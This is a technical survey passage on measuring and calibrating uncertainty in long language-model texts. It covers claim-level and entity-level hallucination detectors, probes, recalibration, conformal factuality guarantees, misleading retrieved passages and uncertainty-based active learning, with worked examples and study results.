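If a text makes 30 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. A perfect detector that gives each text a single score would flag the other 79% of texts, but the reader of a flagged text would still have to check all 30 claims to find, on average, about two false ones.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 write biographies and short texts on science and geography. Each text contained about 25 claims, and between 65% and 79% of each model's claims were true. If each claim had an independent 75% chance of being true, fewer than one text in a thousand would be free of errors. In practice errors cluster, since a model that gets a birthplace wrong may also invent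 a school there, but the reader still needs to know which claims to doubt.

### Splitting, scoring and checking

Software usually splits the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and gives each claim an uncertainty score. A person or program then checks the claims with the highest uncertainty against sources.

Every step can add errors. A language model usually splits the text into claims, and it may drop a claim or remove words that made it true, so that "he claimed to be a doctor" becomes "he was a doctor". Scores based on token probabilities also require matching each claim to its words in the text. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) left out about 5% of the claims by Vicuna-13B, an open model, because they could not match them. The score may then rank a false claim as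 less uncertain than a true one. Finally, the check may retrieve a page about another person of the same name, or misread the right page. In the same study, FactScore, a widely used program in which a language model compares each claim with Wikipedia, agreed with human annotators on only 77 of 100 claims.

The procedure misses a false claim if any step fails. If the splitting preserves 95% of the false claims, the score flags 80% of those, and the check correctly identifies 80% of the flagged ones, the procedure finds 61% of the false claims.

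### Two ways to score a claim

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which the second section described for a single word, to find false claims in long texts. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a model's choice of the next word: uncertainty about which fact to mention next, about how to phrase it, and about the fact itself. CCP is meant to measure only the last, because the other two have little to do with whether a claim is true.

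Suppose a model writes "She moved to Holland in 1962", with these invented probabilities:

| Word written | Same meaning | Contradicts it | Starts a different claim | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland, 20% | the Netherlands, 10% | Belgium, 10% | study, 60% | 30/40 = 75% |
| 1962, 60% | none | 1963, 20% | search (of work), 20% | 60/80 = 75% |

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words. Function words such as "to" count as 1, and this example treats "moved" the same way for simplicity. The claim that she moved to Holland has an uncertainty of 0.25, and the claim that she moved there in 1962 has an uncertainty of 0.44. Plain sequence probability over the same two words would give 0.80 and 0.88, mostly because the model might have written about her studies instead. With a threshold of 0.4, the software would highlight only "in 1962", because it doesn't highlight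 words that also belong to a reliable claim.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people, using FactScore's verdicts as labels. On the English texts of four models, CCP's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for sequence probability. CCP's AUROC was lowest for GPT-3.5, whose interface returned only five alternatives per token. All the scores got worse as the test included later sentences, perhaps because the models began with well-known facts and moved on to harder ones.

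The other approach needs only text. The software asks the model to write the whole text again several times and measures how often the new versions support each claim:

confidence in claim s = (1/m) × Σ P(text j entails s), summed over m new texts.

Suppose eight of ten new biographies say that she moved to Holland. Four date the move to 1962, two to 1963, and four don't date it. The confidence is then about 0.8 for the move and 0.4 for 1962. A variant that counts only contradictions would give 1962 a confidence of 0.8, because only two biographies contradict it. Bouchard and colleagues found that counting omissions against a claim worked better for all five models on both sets of questions. A detail that a model leaves out of its other drafts is apparently more likely to be false, although this method must also penalise true details that a short biography doesn't need.

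They compared it with two methods that need more computation. One builds a network of all the claims in all the samples and scores each claim by its position in the network. The other turns each claim into a question, asks the model it six times and compares the answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra generations for a text of 25 claims |
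|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ten new texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Network of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| A question for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The questions fail because they can have several right answers. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model's answers vary even if it knows all of her professions. Asking "Was she an actor?" avoids this, but only by giving the answer away. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) also questions the model about its claims, but combines the replies with the agreement between samples. It reports better results than earlier methods on two sets of long texts.

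Scoring whole sentences took less computation but was less accurate, with no AUROC above 0.72. Most claim scores were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE that rarely fell below 0.1. A checker therefore has to adjust these scores on labelled claims before multiplying them by the harm an error would cause, as in the example of the drug's dose and the manufacturer's founding year. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The science and geography questions covered only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, where models probably make fewer mistakes.

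### Single names and dates

A claim can still be several words long, and a reader might prefer to see only the wrong part marked, such as a date. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, built from 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. Each biography came with a list of atomic facts, labelled by whether Wikipedia supported them. GPT-4o divided the text into short units and transferred the labels to them. If Wikipedia supports "Lanny Flaherty is an American" but not "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949", then "American" counts as right and the date as wrong. The researchers corrected the results by hand, and searched the web when GPT-4o disagreed with the original label. Of the 18,785 units in the test, 15% are wrong. *HalluEntity* calls every unit an entity, although many are ordinary phrases or words like "he".

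The preprint *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025) reports the following results with Llama-3-8B. The last three columns show the equivalent counts for an average biography, with 120 units and 18 errors, at each score's best threshold.

| Score | AUROC | Units flagged | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 74 | 13 | 5 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 91 | 15 | 3 |
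| CCP | 0.57 | 120 | 18 | 0 |
| TokenSAR | 0.67 | 35 | 9 | 9 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 31 | 12 | 6 |

CCP found every error only by flagging every unit. It succeeded in the study by Fadeeva and colleagues, but there each model scored its own text. Here Llama and 16 other open models scored biographies written by GPT-3.5, and probabilities from a different model are a biased measure of the writer's own uncertainty, as explained in the second section.

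Focus combines token probability with entropy, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds some of the uncertainty of the earlier tokens that the model attends to. It also gives a score of zero to words that aren't keywords. This last rule must account for part of its lead, because the annotators counted neutral words such as "on" as correct, so scoring them zero raises AUROC without any knowledge of the person. Focus still flagged 19 correct units along with 12 wrong ones.

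Errors were more common at the ends of sentences, where 36% of the last six words were wrong, compared with 9% of the first six. Token probability shows the opposite pattern, with more uncertainty at the start, because a sentence can begin in many ways but its ending is more constrained. In a sentence on the footballer Fernandinho, it marked "began" as uncertain and the ending, "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", as safe. Focus carries uncertainty forward, so it catches more errors at the ends of sentences but also flags more correct endings. Lists also cause false alarms. After "appearing in films such as", several titles are equally good continuations, so each has a low probability even if all are right. TokenSAR can miss false names. Deleting "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the sentence, so TokenSAR gives the word little weight, even though the name may be false.

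Newer detectors have only partly improved on these results. *Enoki* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when simply prompted to mark the errors in the same biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78, the same as Focus. Enoki's own method, which extracts facts from the text, verifies each one and links the verdict to the words concerned, reached 0.80. The difference is larger in the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures what share of the flags are correct as the threshold falls. Enoki scored 0.55, Focus 0.40 and GPT-5.2 0.37, compared with 0.15 for random flagging.

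### Detecting invented names during generation

A probe can score each token while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. They had several open models write detailed texts, then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. Only part of a false entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so they trained the probe to give at least one of the entity's tokens a high score. The entity's score is its highest token score. In a second version, they also trained small adapters inside the model, which can slightly change what the model writes.

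The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on general factual texts and on answers to medical prompts, which the training data did not include. "Caught" is the share of false entities flagged when the threshold is set to flag 10% of the correct ones.

| Score | General: AUROC | General: caught | Medical: AUROC | Medical: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% |
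| Semantic entropy, adapted to long texts | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes' lead is large, but errors in the labels probably inflate it. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged entities. If label errors were that common in the test and unrelated to the scores, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of at most about 0.82, by the formula for random label errors in the third section. The probes score higher than that. So either the labels are more accurate on the real texts than on the planted errors, or the probes have learned some of the labeller's mistakes. The second is plausible because the same procedure labelled both the training and the test texts, and it counted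 an entity as false when the search found too little information. A probe could therefore raise its score by flagging obscure names, even real ones. In the one direct comparison with a person, the labels matched the person's judgments on 84% of 50 entities.

The method also misses false relations between real things, such as a claim that a real chemist studied at a real university she never attended, because neither name is invented. Obeso and colleagues don't consider their probes ready for deployment. When they used them to stop Llama from giving doubtful answers to short factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the right answers.

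### Uncertainty or sources?

Only one of these studies compares uncertainty directly with a check against sources. On the 100 claims that people had labelled, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can be a strong alternative to tools that use external knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. If 20 of the 100 claims were false, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.06, as large as the gap between them. FactScore is also at a disadvantage because it gives yes-or-no verdicts and AUROC measures ranking. Its retrieval model was a version of ChatGPT, so we can infer little from this result about a 2026 model that can search the web.

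Most other claim-level studies can't settle this question because they label claims by checking them against a source. Bouchard and colleagues, for instance, test how well agreement between samples predicts the verdict of a model that has read the Wikipedia article. If that verdict is wrong, an uncertainty score that is right about the claim is counted as wrong.

Uncertainty estimates usually take less time and computation than checking claims by search. CCP added 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, or 3% with a smaller comparison model, although these figures exclude the time spent splitting the text into claims. A linear probe adds almost no time. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each requiring several searches and calls to a language model.

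Uncertainty scores and source checks also fail on different claims. CCP and agreement scoring miss falsehoods that the model has learned, which a source check can catch. Fadeeva and colleagues also warn that CCP is of limited use for events after the model's training. But a source check depends on what people have written down. Yeh and colleagues found true statements labeled "unsupported" because Wikipedia didn't mention them. Uncertainty methods can still score these statements, though the model may have learned little about a person whom few documents describe.

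A search can find the correct date when a text gives a wrong one, but it finds nothing about an invented claim, which Kang and colleagues call a fabrication. Whether a missing source shows that a claim is false depends on the kind of claim. If a court case doesn't appear at the cited volume and page of a complete register, the citation is wrong, and no uncertainty score could be as conclusive. But a minor painter may have moved to Holland even if an encyclopedia doesn't mention it.

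### Looking up only the doubtful claims

The two methods can be combined by using uncertainty to choose which claims to look up. Fadeeva and colleagues briefly describe such a system, built by Varshney and colleagues (2023). It picks out the key parts of a text, estimates their uncertainty from token probabilities and checks the most uncertain ones against an external source.

Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. They deleted the claims instead of checking them, but their result can be used to estimate how much uncertainty could reduce the work of checking. Out of 100 claims, 28 were false to begin with and about 5 of the 50 remaining claims were false, so the removed half contained about 23 false claims. Someone who looked up only that half would find 82% of the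 errors, if the look-up recognised every one, compared with 50% for a random half.

Deletion needs no sources, but here it would remove 27 true claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes CURE, a method that trains a model to state its confidence in each claim as it reasons and to leave out the doubtful ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets the cut-off to guarantee a level of factuality, an approach the next section examines. Bouchard and colleagues warn that an edited text may look more trustworthy than it is, because the reader no longer sees where the model was unsure.

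Selective checking saves money only if the scores cost less than the look-ups they avoid. In a text of 25 claims, skipping half avoids about 12 look-ups, but agreement scoring requires the model to write the text five to ten more times. That saves money if a lawyer spends minutes on each look-up, but may not if a program does a quick search. CCP and probes cost so little that they save money almost from the first look-up they avoid, but CCP's weaker ranking would leave more errors among the unchecked claims.

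Agreement scoring also misses a particular kind of error, the false claims that the model repeats in most of its drafts. A checker can estimate how many errors remain by also looking up a few randomly chosen claims that seem safe. In the example above, 20 such checks would find two errors on average. That would be a reason to check the remaining claims in a legal brief, but perhaps not in a quiz.

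## Can labelled examples repair the scores?

Each time a checker looks up a claim that seemed safe, the verdict provides a labelled example. With a few hundred of these, a developer can recalibrate a score by measuring how often answers are right at each of its values. The developer can also use the labels to train a new detector, or to set a threshold meant to keep the average error rate below a target. These methods work best when the labelled questions resemble the ones users will ask.

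### Correcting the numbers

In the first section, reading score A's 99% as 100% and its 95% as zero made it perfect. For a real confidence score s, a common method is to fit the curve

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b)))

to labelled answers. A curve that always rises, as this one does if w is positive, can bring the ECE almost to zero, but it keeps the answers in order and so can't change the AUROC.

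In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace this curve with a small neural network whose only input is the raw score. They call the method Truth AnChoring. They applied it to ten scores from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. For Ministral-3-8B, the mean ECE of the ten scores fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, from 0.33 to 0.06 on SciQ and from 0.35 to 0.14 on PopQA. Large drops were to be expected, because some of the raw scores, such as entropy, were never meant to be probabilities.

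The mean AUROC also rose, by 0.03 to 0.05, which a rising curve could not have achieved. Individual results show where the gain came from:

| Model, questions and score | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA, sequence probability | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA, CoE-C | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
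| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA, stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

CoE-C tracks how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. For Gemma on PopQA, it ranked answers mostly in the wrong order, and the network learned to reverse that order, which turns an AUROC of 0.18 into 0.82. In the third row, the network must have learned a curve that rises in some places and falls in others. But the raw score in that row is suspiciously low. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy with the same model on TriviaQA, without any repair. The repaired score is still far below that, so the problem may be how the raw score was computed.

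In the last row, recalibration made a well-calibrated score much worse, possibly because Srey and colleagues used the AUROC on held-out answers to decide when to stop training. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers, so if the ranking is right from the start, it can't show that the scores' values still need adjusting.

They also prove a limit on what recalibration can do. Let I be the mutual information between a score and correctness, and p the share of right answers. Then

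|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))).

If half of the answers are right and the mutual information I between the score and correctness is 0.02 nats, the AUROC can't exceed 0.70. Recalibration can't raise this limit, because no function of a score contains more information about correctness than the score itself.

### How many labels recalibration needs

Eight labels reduced Ministral's mean ECE on TriviaQA from 0.27 to 0.15, and 128 labels reduced it to 0.11. But training the network on only eight labels can make the ranking worse. On PopQA, it cut the mean AUROC from 0.77 to 0.26, presumably because the labels didn't show whether higher scores meant that answers were more or less likely to be correct. A curve that can only rise would have avoided this because it can't reverse the ranking.

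Srey and colleagues also report that recalibration tolerates wrong labels. When they corrupted half of the training labels for TriviaQA, the ECE fell to 0.04, lower than with clean labels. But a score can have a low ECE and still be useless for finding errors, as score B in the first section shows. If they flipped a random half of the labels, the labels carried no information, and the network could learn little more than to give every answer about the same confidence. In the same experiment on SciQ, the mean AUROC dropped to 0.50.

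Calibration also worsens when the training and test questions come from different datasets. On PopQA, Ministral's mean ECE was 0.14 after training on PopQA, 0.17 after training on SciQ and 0.26 after training on TriviaQA. Even 0.26 is better than the raw scores' 0.35, but a checker who multiplied these confidences by the harm an error would cause would often choose the wrong claims to check.

One cause of such failures is a change in the error rate. In the first section's example, a flagged answer had a 17% chance of being wrong when 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, but a 50% chance when 200 were. If nothing else has changed, a developer can correct for this:

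new odds of error = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

For a flagged answer, the old odds of an error are 40 to 190. The overall odds of an error rise from 50 to 950 to 200 to 800, a factor of 4.75. Multiplying the old odds for a flagged answer by this factor gives new odds of 1 to 1, which is correct. The correction needs an estimate of the new error rate, and a small random sample of labelled answers may be enough to provide it. The correction does not help if the new questions also change how the score behaves on right or wrong answers.

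### Training a new detector

A trained detector can use information that the raw score lacks, so its ranking can improve. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, trained probes on the internal states of three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used 70% of the labelled answers from each question set for training and the rest for testing, but don't state how many that was. These are mean AUROCs over the three models:

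| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Probe on several tokens | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The gain is largest on TruthfulQA, whose questions elicit popular misconceptions that token probabilities tend to miss. The probes add almost nothing on TriviaQA. Zhou and colleagues propose averaging the states of several tokens, selected partly by uncertainty, but a much simpler probe on the last token does equally well. They also tried several selections and reported the best one, which favours their method.

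Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on 700 labelled questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions). The probe reads the model's state just before it starts to answer, so software can withhold an answer without first generating it. But like any score computed from the question alone, the probe's score is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question. Phillips and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to combine the probe with semantic entropy.

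| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: both | MedicalQA: entropy | MedicalQA: probe | MedicalQA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

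The paper concludes that combining the two kinds of signal generally helps. Adding the probe to the average token log-probability did raise the AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. Adding it to semantic entropy, the best single score on average, raised the AUROC in only 5 of 12, and lowered it by 0.14 for Ministral on MedicalQA.

This may be because the combination learned its weights from the same 700 answers used to train the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit 700 answers very closely, so it looks more reliable on them than it is on new questions, and the regression gives it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the bias but call it mild. A developer can avoid it by training the probe on some of the answers and the combination on others.

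Neither study tested its probes on a different kind of question. In other studies, the probes of Tan and colleagues did slightly worse on a new subject, while the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues did not. CUE, an earlier method, corrects an uncertainty score using a small language model's representation of the text. In the comparison by Srey and colleagues, CUE raised Ministral's mean AUROC by 0.07 on the question sets it was trained on but lowered it slightly on the others. The features that helped CUE most seem to have been specific to the training questions.

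### Combining many scores

A regression can also combine scores that need no access to internal states. Bouchard and Chauhan had already tuned a weighted average of scores on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) extended this to program code and long texts, and tried other ways of combining the scores. Their inputs include agreement between ten samples, token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, none of which is a current flagship.

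The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 cases. On the five sets of short answers, the mean gain was about 0.03, with up to 700 labels for training. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of mathematics problems, where the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90. Calibration also improved, and the best combination's ECE never exceeded 0.06.

Chauhan and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best single score, which a developer could not do, so they note that the real gain from combining scores may be larger. But their figure for the combination is also the best of four methods. Small gains also mean little, because the best of all the scores in their results is sometimes as much as 0.01 below the best in a subgroup of those scores, which could not happen if both came from identical data.

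Logistic regression often reached its full performance with 100 to 200 labelled answers. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, needed 300 to 500 but sometimes did better. For long texts, these numbers count whole texts, each containing about 32 claims, so labelling even 50 texts means judging about 1,600 claims. There is still a good argument for training a combination of scores, because a developer needs labels anyway to find the best single score, and the same labels can train the regression with little extra work.

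Developers without access to token probabilities lose little. Combining scores computed from text alone gave better results than the best individual text-based score in 19 of 20 cases. Combining only token-based scores from a single answer did better than the best individual score in 11 of 20, probably because those scores all measure nearly the same thing.

Chauhan and colleagues trained the combinations on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, such as two sets of mathematics problems, or texts about rivers and texts about edible mushrooms. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the combination still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. This is reassuring for a company whose questions change slightly over time. They did not test transfer from mathematics to general knowledge, or from one model to another, and they expect that the losses there could be much larger.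 AUROC also measures only ranking, and the PopQA figures above suggest that calibration suffers more.

### Choosing a threshold

Even with a better score, a developer still has to decide which answers to withhold. The obvious method is to try thresholds on labelled answers and keep the one that meets a target error rate while withholding the fewest answers. Phillips and colleagues did this with 150 answers held out of training. They set targets from 5% to 30% errors among the answers given, then measured the actual error rate on another 150 questions.

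For semantic entropy, the actual error rate differed from the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 11 on BioASQ. The difference was 41 points on MedicalQA, but this figure is hard to interpret because the models answered only about a fifth of those questions correctly, and when a system withheld every answer, the study used the unfiltered model's error rate. Adding the probe brought the result closer to the target in 5 of 12 cases.

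Chance alone can make a threshold miss its target error rate by a wide margin. If 60 of the 150 answers pass the threshold and 3 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Picking the most permissive threshold that meets the target makes this worse, because it tends to select one whose error rate on those 150 answers was low by chance.

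Conformal prediction allows for this kind of luck. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled calibration examples and wants at most 10% errors. For each example, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which the output would have been acceptable. With n examples and an error target α, the rule is to take the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 examples and a 10% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

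A new case also has a lowest acceptable threshold, but it is unknown. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to hold any place when all 100 are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration value, in which case the output is acceptable. This argument for the rule assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, but it does assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

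The number of examples limits how strict the target can be. A 1% target with 99 examples requires the 99th smallest value, which is the largest. A 0.1% target would require at least 999 examples.

### Removing claims from a text

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this rule to generated texts. They start from the idea that a less specific statement is more likely to be true. For example, a model that names the wrong town as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may still be right that he was born in Kentucky. In practice, they make a text less specific by deleting its least certain claims.

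Suppose a calibration text contains five claims:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | true | true | false | true | false |

The software has to delete every claim with a confidence of 0.70 or less for all the remaining claims to be true, so this text's value is 0.70. This also deletes one true claim, which has a confidence of 0.60. A text without errors has a value of zero. Labellers can save some work by checking claims from highest to lowest confidence and stopping at the first false one, because the claims below it don't affect the value.

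If the 90th smallest of the 99 values is 0.80, the software deletes every claim that scores 0.80 or lower from each new text. On average, at least 90% of the resulting texts will contain no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto report that the share of GPT-4's outputs without errors rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Google searches and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while most of the claims remained.

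"False" here means that the reference doesn't support the claim. If the calibration labels came from a fact checker that used a flawed reference or tended to accept vague claims, the guarantee applies only to that checker's verdicts.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for any score, even a random one, because the software can always delete more claims. Suppose each text has 25 claims, 7 of them false, and the target is for 90% of texts to have no false claims left after deletion. If each claim's score is drawn independently from one of two bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for false claims, the results are as follows.

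| AUROC of the score | True claims kept, out of 18 | Texts left empty | Texts with an error, among those not empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 69% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 0% | 10% |

In the previous section, agreement between samples achieved an AUROC of about 0.75. A score with that AUROC would leave two true claims out of 18. Even a score with an AUROC of 0.90 would remove nearly two thirds of the true claims. GPT-4's texts kept more because many started with few or no errors.

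The last column shows another problem. An empty text counts as a success because it contains no false claim. With the random score, 10% of all texts contain an error, as promised, but only 31% of the texts aren't empty, and almost a third of those contain an error.

The 90% is also an average over all questions. If 80% of the questions are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones, a system could be free of errors on 98% of the first group and only 58% of the second and still meet the target. The guarantee would be of little use to someone who asks only about obscure people. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but that takes 99 labelled texts per group.

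The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the true success rate of a single threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A developer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year could therefore have a success rate of 85% for that whole year.

Finally, the method assumes that the new texts resemble the calibration texts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines models that answer from retrieved documents and lists ordinary events that can break this assumption. Users may phrase their questions differently, or the company may switch to another model for writing the answers or splitting them into claims. The paper tests the method with shifted calibration sets and with inserted distractors.

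A shift can break the guarantee even if the score works as well as before. Suppose a developer calibrates the threshold on texts with three false claims each, then applies it to texts with seven. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the threshold has a 96.5% chance of deleting each false claim. It therefore has a 90% chance of deleting all the false claims in a calibration text, but only a 78% chance in a new one.

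### Misleading documents

A shift is more dangerous when the new material also makes wrong answers look more certain. Zhou and colleagues took questions that come with a supporting passage and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to suggest a plausible wrong answer. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one. In their opening example, Qwen2.5-7B names Joe Biden as president of the United States, but after reading that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it names Oliver Trump.

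On some questions, a model usually answered correctly without a passage and usually got the answer wrong with the misleading one. A useful uncertainty score should rise in these cases, but the three models' epistemic uncertainty tended to fall, most clearly for Gemma3-12B. For gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model, it stayed roughly the same.

There are two reasons to read this result with care. The prompt for supplied passages told the models to answer only from the sources, so a model that repeated the false claim was following its instructions. By the definitions in the first section, its answer is faithful to the document and factually wrong, and low uncertainty may be an accurate sign of the former. The measure of uncertainty is also questionable. It uses the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities:

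epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1), summed over the K largest logits aₖ.

Adding 10 to every logit would lower this uncertainty value but leave all the token probabilities unchanged, so the fall in uncertainty may partly reflect a general rise in the logits. The answers give some independent evidence of a real fall. With misleading passages, most questions had few or no correct answers among the 15, which suggests that sampling would often have shown the model repeating the same false answer.

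Labels collected on reliable documents would mislead a company whose chatbot reads web pages containing false claims. A recalibration curve fitted to those labels would treat low uncertainty as a sign of a right answer, and a conformal threshold set with them would let the false claims through. A probe might do better, but Zhou and colleagues report no probe results for misleading passages. The calibration set has to include bad documents about as often as users will encounter them, which is hard to arrange if someone is planting them.

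A developer can detect when a guarantee has stopped holding by periodically labelling a fresh random sample of outputs. If the true failure rate is still 10%, a sample of 100 texts will contain 20 or more failures only about once in 500 tries, so a count that high suggests the rate has risen.

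## Does uncertainty pick the right examples for people to label?

Checking random samples takes people's time, and most of the labels only confirm that an output was right. Active learning tries to get more from each label by using the model's uncertainty to choose the examples. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the software trains a model on the labels it has, selects new examples from an unlabelled pool, and passes them to a person to label. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. The nurses in the first section, who had time to label 200 patients' messages, might label 50, retrain the model, and use the new version to choose the next 50.

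### Three selection rules

Uncertainty sampling is the most common way to choose examples for labeling, and *LLM on a Budget* (2025) attributes its popularity to its simplicity and efficiency. It has three standard versions. Least confidence selects the example whose most likely class has the lowest probability. Margin selects the one with the smallest gap in probability between its two most likely classes. Entropy selects the one whose probabilities are spread most evenly across the classes.

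With two classes, the three rules always agree, because each depends only on how close the higher probability is to 50%. With three classes they can disagree. Suppose the nurses' model sorts messages into urgent, routine and billing:

| Message | Urgent, routine, billing | 1 − highest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rash after a new tablet | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
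| "Please call me back" | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| A question about a hospital visit | 0.22, 0.22, 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

Margin puts the rash first, while least confidence and entropy put "Please call me back" first. Least confidence and entropy rank the other two messages differently, so no two rules give the same order. Margin makes the best choice here, because a nurse can judge a rash but can't tell any better than the model what the caller wants. This is luck, since the rule uses only the probabilities. None of the rules accounts for the fact that confusing urgent with routine does more harm than confusing routine with billing.

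### What a label would teach the model

A better rule would estimate how much the model would learn from each label. For example, if the only classes are urgent and routine, two versions of the model might fit the existing labels equally well. Both might give "Please call me back" a 50% probability of being urgent, while one gives the message about the rash 90% and the other gives it 10%. The averaged prediction is 50–50 for both messages, so the three rules rank them equally.

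If a nurse labels the rash urgent, the probability that the version that predicted 90% is right rises from 50% to 90%, and the uncertainty about which version is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47. A routine label would do the same for the other version, so either label provides 0.53 bits of information. A label for "Please call me back" provides none, because both versions predicted it equally well.

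This quantity is the expected information gain, which equals the epistemic part of the decomposition in the first section (here 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits). Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) uses it to select examples. BALD needs several versions of the model, so it suits small classifiers best. Because expected information gain measures how much a label would reveal about the model, it can be high for a strange message that is unlike anything patients usually write.

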